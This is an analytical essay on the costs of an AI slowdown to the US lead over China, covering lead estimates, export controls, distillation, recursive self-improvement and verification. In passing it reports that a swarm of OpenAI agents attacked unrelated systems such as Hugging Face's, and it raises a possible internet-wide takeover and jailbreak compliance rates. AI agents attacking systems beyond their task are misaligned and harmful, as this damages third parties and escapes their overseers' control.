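An AI leader that slows down gives up part of its lead. How much it loses depends on how far ahead it is, how fast its rivals move, and how much of their progress comes from copying. These became practical questions in autumn 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a slowdown and the company delayed work on its next model.

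### The proposals

Amodei gave two reasons in September. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that, during the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the entire internet.

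He proposed three steps:

- Each leading AI company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made this difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complied.

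Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei called for talks with China "while also holding the line on export controls", the American restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei also asked Congress to pass three bills on chips.

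The second essay also proposed a speed limit. A company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait itself, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company had also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.) Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

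Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, expects a much smaller effect. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime, though he considers this a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the coming period of rapid progress, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

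Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic gave anything up when it declared a six-week pause in pretraining. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining some models and would now use its computers for later stages of training. Evaluators inside the company could answer that question.

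### Objections from Washington, Beijing and elsewhere

American officials object that China would keep going if the United States slowed down. Mike Johnson was arguing only against a moratorium, but others made a broader case for speed. Vice President J. D. Vance had earlier worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote both men in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* as examples of a way of thinking they reject. Amodei also takes the objection seriously, and told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China chose not to slow down.

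Many Chinese commentators see the proposal as an attempt to contain their country. The journalist Qi Xijia interviewed several for Global Times, a state newspaper (*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, 2026). Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that American companies wanted others to slow down because they were finding it harder to stay ahead, and he predicted that none of them would slow down themselves. Anthropic's delay counts slightly against that prediction. Still, the suspicion of containment is understandable, because the proposal asks China to accept limits on its AI while America continues to deny it chips. Sakharov thought Stalin would have taken an American halt on the hydrogen bomb for a trick, and Ma's reaction is similar. Another expert Qi interviewed, Zhou Mi, called for the major economies to coordinate, so people who oppose containment may not oppose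 an agreement.

Other critics think the leading companies are protecting themselves. David Sacks, a former White House official, called the plan "a regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) points out that Amodei's first essay appeared a day after news that Anthropic might raise $100 billion by selling shares to the public. The company had also ordered enormous amounts of computing power. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that large companies could absorb the cost of audits and safety tests while smaller ones struggled. After 1962, stricter rules for American drug companies similarly hurt research most at small firms.

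The timing of the share sale is weaker evidence of self-interest than it looks. Martin notes that AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown, which a company about to sell shares would normally want to avoid. Even if the companies are acting out of self-interest, the plan could still be right, although their self-interest would be a good reason not to let them write the rules.

Some writers doubt that AI is a race a country can lose. The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no finish line and that rivals copy each advance so quickly that they also benefit when a country goes faster. They think a country could win for good only by using a temporary advantage to disable the other permanently. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Bauschard questions the assumption that the United States would still control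 an AI powerful enough to outweigh everything else.

Anthropic agrees that there is no finish line, but it still thinks short leads matter. Its *2028* (2026) gives the example of Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, China's government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone fixed the flaws. So even a lead of a few months could do lasting harm.

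### How far ahead is the United States?

Estimates of the American lead range from about two months to a year. Graylin wrote in spring 2026 that it had shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. In May, Anthropic said it was "at least several months". In November, Amodei wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Other measures compare test scores. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year. By October it was about 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But Stanford's AI Index for 2026 had already put it at 2.7%, which suggests that the measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests.

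Converting a percentage gap in test scores into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising. If the best American model scores 80 on a test and the best Chinese model scores 75, the gap is about 6%. That puts China five months behind if the best scores rise by one point a month, but only two months behind if they rise by 2.5 points a month. Score gaps also shrink as models approach the maximum score, even if one model is still much better at harder work.

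Most comparisons cover only released models. American companies often have better unreleased ones, so the gap in what each country has developed may be larger than the gap in public scores. The estimates also come from interested parties. Anthropic wants stricter export controls, and China's state media want to show that the controls have failed. Nine months is the middle of Amodei's range, but he wrote that American companies rarely exceed that range, so nine months is a fairly generous estimate of the lead.

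### What keeps China behind, and what helps it keep up

Chips are America's clearest advantage. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the problem but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

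Chinese companies have found ways around the controls. American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers sent another $3 billion of chips through Malaysia. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their main models in data centres in Southeast Asia, which was possible because American law at the time covered chip sales but not remote access to chips.

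Better algorithms can partly replace chips. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, though he still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, put the emphasis differently in its May paper, writing that most gains had historically come from using more computing power.

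An estimate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) implies that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about sixfold each year. At that rate, a company whose algorithms are nine months out of date needs nearly four times as much computing power as the leader to get the same result. Older algorithms therefore multiply the disadvantage of a Chinese company that has few chips. But algorithms are easier to steal or copy than chips, so a lead that depends on algorithms may not last as long.

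Finding better algorithms also takes computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas. Anthropic cites a study that found America could have an elevenfold advantage in computing power if it tightened its controls. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. By this formula, a country with equally good researchers but one-eleventh of the computing power would make about a third as much progress.

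Chinese companies can also learn directly from American models through distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Graylin replies that most AI companies distil their own models and one another's, and that China has about half of the world's AI researchers. Both could be right, because even skilled researchers may save a great deal of time by copying.

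Rivals can learn something even from a model whose methods are secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which worked through problems at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about how it had built the model, but other companies now knew that the approach worked. DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. American hydrogen bomb tests had helped Soviet physicists in a similar way.

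Graylin thinks export controls are failing, because the gap shrank while the government tightened them. That is weak evidence, since China might have caught up faster without them. His argument that the controls encourage China to develop its own chips is stronger, although Anthropic sees little sign that these will soon rival American ones.

### How much of the lead would remain?

Suppose a leader is nine months ahead and halves its speed for a year, so it makes six months' worth of progress. If the follower continues at full speed, it makes 12 months' worth, and the lead shrinks to 9 + 6 − 12 = 3 months. If the follower slows to three-quarters speed because it partly copies the leader, it makes nine months' worth, and the lead shrinks only to six months.

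The follower would slow to three-quarters speed if half of its progress came from copying and that half slowed in step with the leader. If two-thirds came from copying, it would slow to two-thirds speed, and the leader would keep seven months of its lead. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore argue that the present gap matters less than the gap that would exist if America slowed down. They separate what China can do by itself from what it gets from spying and from American chips and models.

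A year at half speed gives the leader six extra months for safety work but shrinks its lead. A second such year would bring the total to 12 months, the low end of the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

| Lead at the start | Follower's speed | After one year (6 months gained) | After two years (12 months gained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Full | 3 months behind | 9 months behind |
| 3 months | Three-quarters | Level | 3 months behind |
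| 9 months | Full | 3 months ahead | 3 months behind |
| 9 months | Three-quarters | 6 months ahead | 3 months ahead |
| 24 months | Full | 18 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
| 24 months | Three-quarters | 21 months ahead | 18 months ahead |

A nine-month lead would therefore be enough for one extra year only if China depended heavily on copying. Even then, gaining two extra years would take four years at half speed and use up the whole lead. The 24 months in the table is the top of the range Anthropic thinks America could reach by stopping smuggling and distillation. That explains why Amodei wants to combine a slowdown with stricter controls, and why Chinese commentators find it hard to tell the combination from containment.

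The arithmetic is too simple in several ways. A follower nine months behind still has the leader's existing models to copy, so it might not slow down at first. But once it catches up, it has nobody left to copy, so the table probably overstates how far ahead it would get. The leader could also return to full speed if it saw the gap closing. And China sometimes slows its own companies. When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to Chinese companies, Beijing required the companies to get approval first, and Graylin reports that Nvidia appeared to have sold none by spring 2026.

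Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that America was serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, America would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* takes a similar view of an earlier proposal by Amodei, objecting that an arrangement that leaves out much of the world will struggle to verify what others are doing or to win their acceptance.

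A company has less room to slow down than a country. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, it would lose half its lead by stopping all work for six weeks. By Lifland's estimate, Anthropic's actual delay would reduce such a lead by about 3%. A company can make a gesture like this alone, but working at half speed for a year would put it behind unless its American rivals slowed too.

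### Can an AI leader get stuck with a bad design?

Britain's railways and nuclear reactors lasted for decades, so an early mistake could be expensive to correct. AI companies train new models every few months, so the leader can use a better design in its next model, just as its rivals can. The spread of o1's approach shows how quickly companies can change direction.

In AI, a follower has already overtaken the leader. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to take the lead. Google was not stuck with an older design and could have developed the transformer just as well itself. This is a case of imitation, and it does not suggest that Google would have gained by working more slowly.

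Customers can change models quickly too. Graylin reports that the most popular model among users of Cursor, a programming tool, changed almost every month in 2025. A company that falls behind can lose customers fast but can also win them back with its next model.

Chips, data centres and software are harder to replace. Anthropic's commitments include more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years and about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX, according to Global Times. Most Chinese models still run on Nvidia chips, so Chinese engineers write software for an American product. Export controls give them a reason to switch to Chinese chips, and the software they write for those chips could later help China sell complete systems abroad.

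Chinese companies' open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, may also be hard to replace. They made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, according to a report cited by Global Times. Graylin writes that they are becoming the basis of national AI projects in many poorer countries. A government that has trained its staff and built its services around one of these models may not switch to an American model that scores a few points higher.

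America would therefore risk more by staying out of foreign markets than by training its next model more slowly. Amodei's speed limit would restrict how companies use new models in research but would not stop them from selling the models they already have. Slower progress could still make those models less attractive if Chinese companies offered something as good for a tenth of the price.

Some uses of AI rely on older models. Graylin writes that approving a model for secret American military work can take more than a year, and that planners of operations against Iran reportedly used one that was 20 months old. Faster approvals might do more for American military strength than finishing the next model a few months sooner.

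### If AI speeds up its own development

Recursive self-improvement could greatly increase the progress lost to a short delay. Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an independent assessment reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). If speed keeps doubling every year, a nine-month lead will represent twice as much progress next year as it does now, and each month of delay will lose twice as much. In RAND's model, the lead compounded in every run in which AI sped up its own improvement.

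In the assessment, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli thinks the true share is under half, because Anthropic also had good reason to give its researchers more computing power as AI made them more productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration would predict superintelligence within a year. But one doubling does not show that the acceleration will compound.

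Arbel and Tokson doubt that it will. They note that each further improvement in a model has usually required a much larger increase in computing power, and they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to limit progress. In that case, a rival could catch up once its own models began to improve themselves. They wrote this in May, before METR's findings, which make fast self-improvement more plausible but don't show how long it can last.

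A delay also matters more if it interrupts the use of AI to improve AI. This is why Lifland expects waiting periods to have a much larger effect than Anthropic's delay to pretraining. He estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days after every improvement would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If only American companies waited and China's timetable did not change, a nine-month lead would shrink to about seven months at the first milestone and to between four and five and a half months at the second. A three-month lead would be gone by the second milestone.

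Rapid AI self-improvement would make full-speed development dangerous, but it would also make each month of delay lose more ground to rivals. Kaplan writes that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, given how uncertain they are about alignment. If AI begins to improve itself rapidly, researchers will have less time to find faults in each model before it helps to build the next. A government that waited until then to slow down would lose the most ground for each month of delay.

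### The cost of checking on one another

Companies that slow down together need a way to compare their progress. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Companies would agree on a series of limits and would not go below each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

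*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Pachocki published OpenAI's figures and admitted that they gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's figures and pointed out that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore obey a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable.

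More detailed checks could reveal more to rivals. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust. That may be good enough for a domestic agreement, but China's government would be less likely to accept the word of an American evaluator that had seen evidence it could not share.

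### What could a slower leader gain?

The main gain would be a lower risk of disaster, which would benefit the country that slowed as well as everyone else. No one can measure that benefit yet. It depends on whether researchers can use the extra time to make AI safer, and Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether a year or two would be nearly enough.

Safety rules might also slow AI development less than their opponents expect. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can help companies innovate, and that any lead gained by dropping them would vanish within months. Some of his evidence comes from research on environmental rules, which has mixed findings and is more relevant to audits and safety tests than to a deliberate limit on the speed of research.

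Customers might pay more for a safer product, but the popularity of Chinese models suggests that many care more about price. American government testers found that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests that used a common trick to get round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Banks, hospitals and armies may care more about safety, because they have more to lose if a model misbehaves.

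Having fewer accidents could also protect a careful company, as it probably helped Waymo, unless the government responded to a rival's accident by restricting every company. Amodei wanted each leading company to act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it, and lawmakers might respond to a worse incident as if it had happened at all of them.

Better security is the gain most directly tied to keeping a lead, because a nine-month lead could suddenly disappear if China stole the leader's best model. Suppose Anthropic's six-week delay had set its progress back by the full six weeks. Security alone would still have justified the delay if it had cut the chance of such a theft by more than about 17 percentage points. If the delay set progress back by only two or three days, as Lifland estimates, a cut of about one percentage point would be enough.
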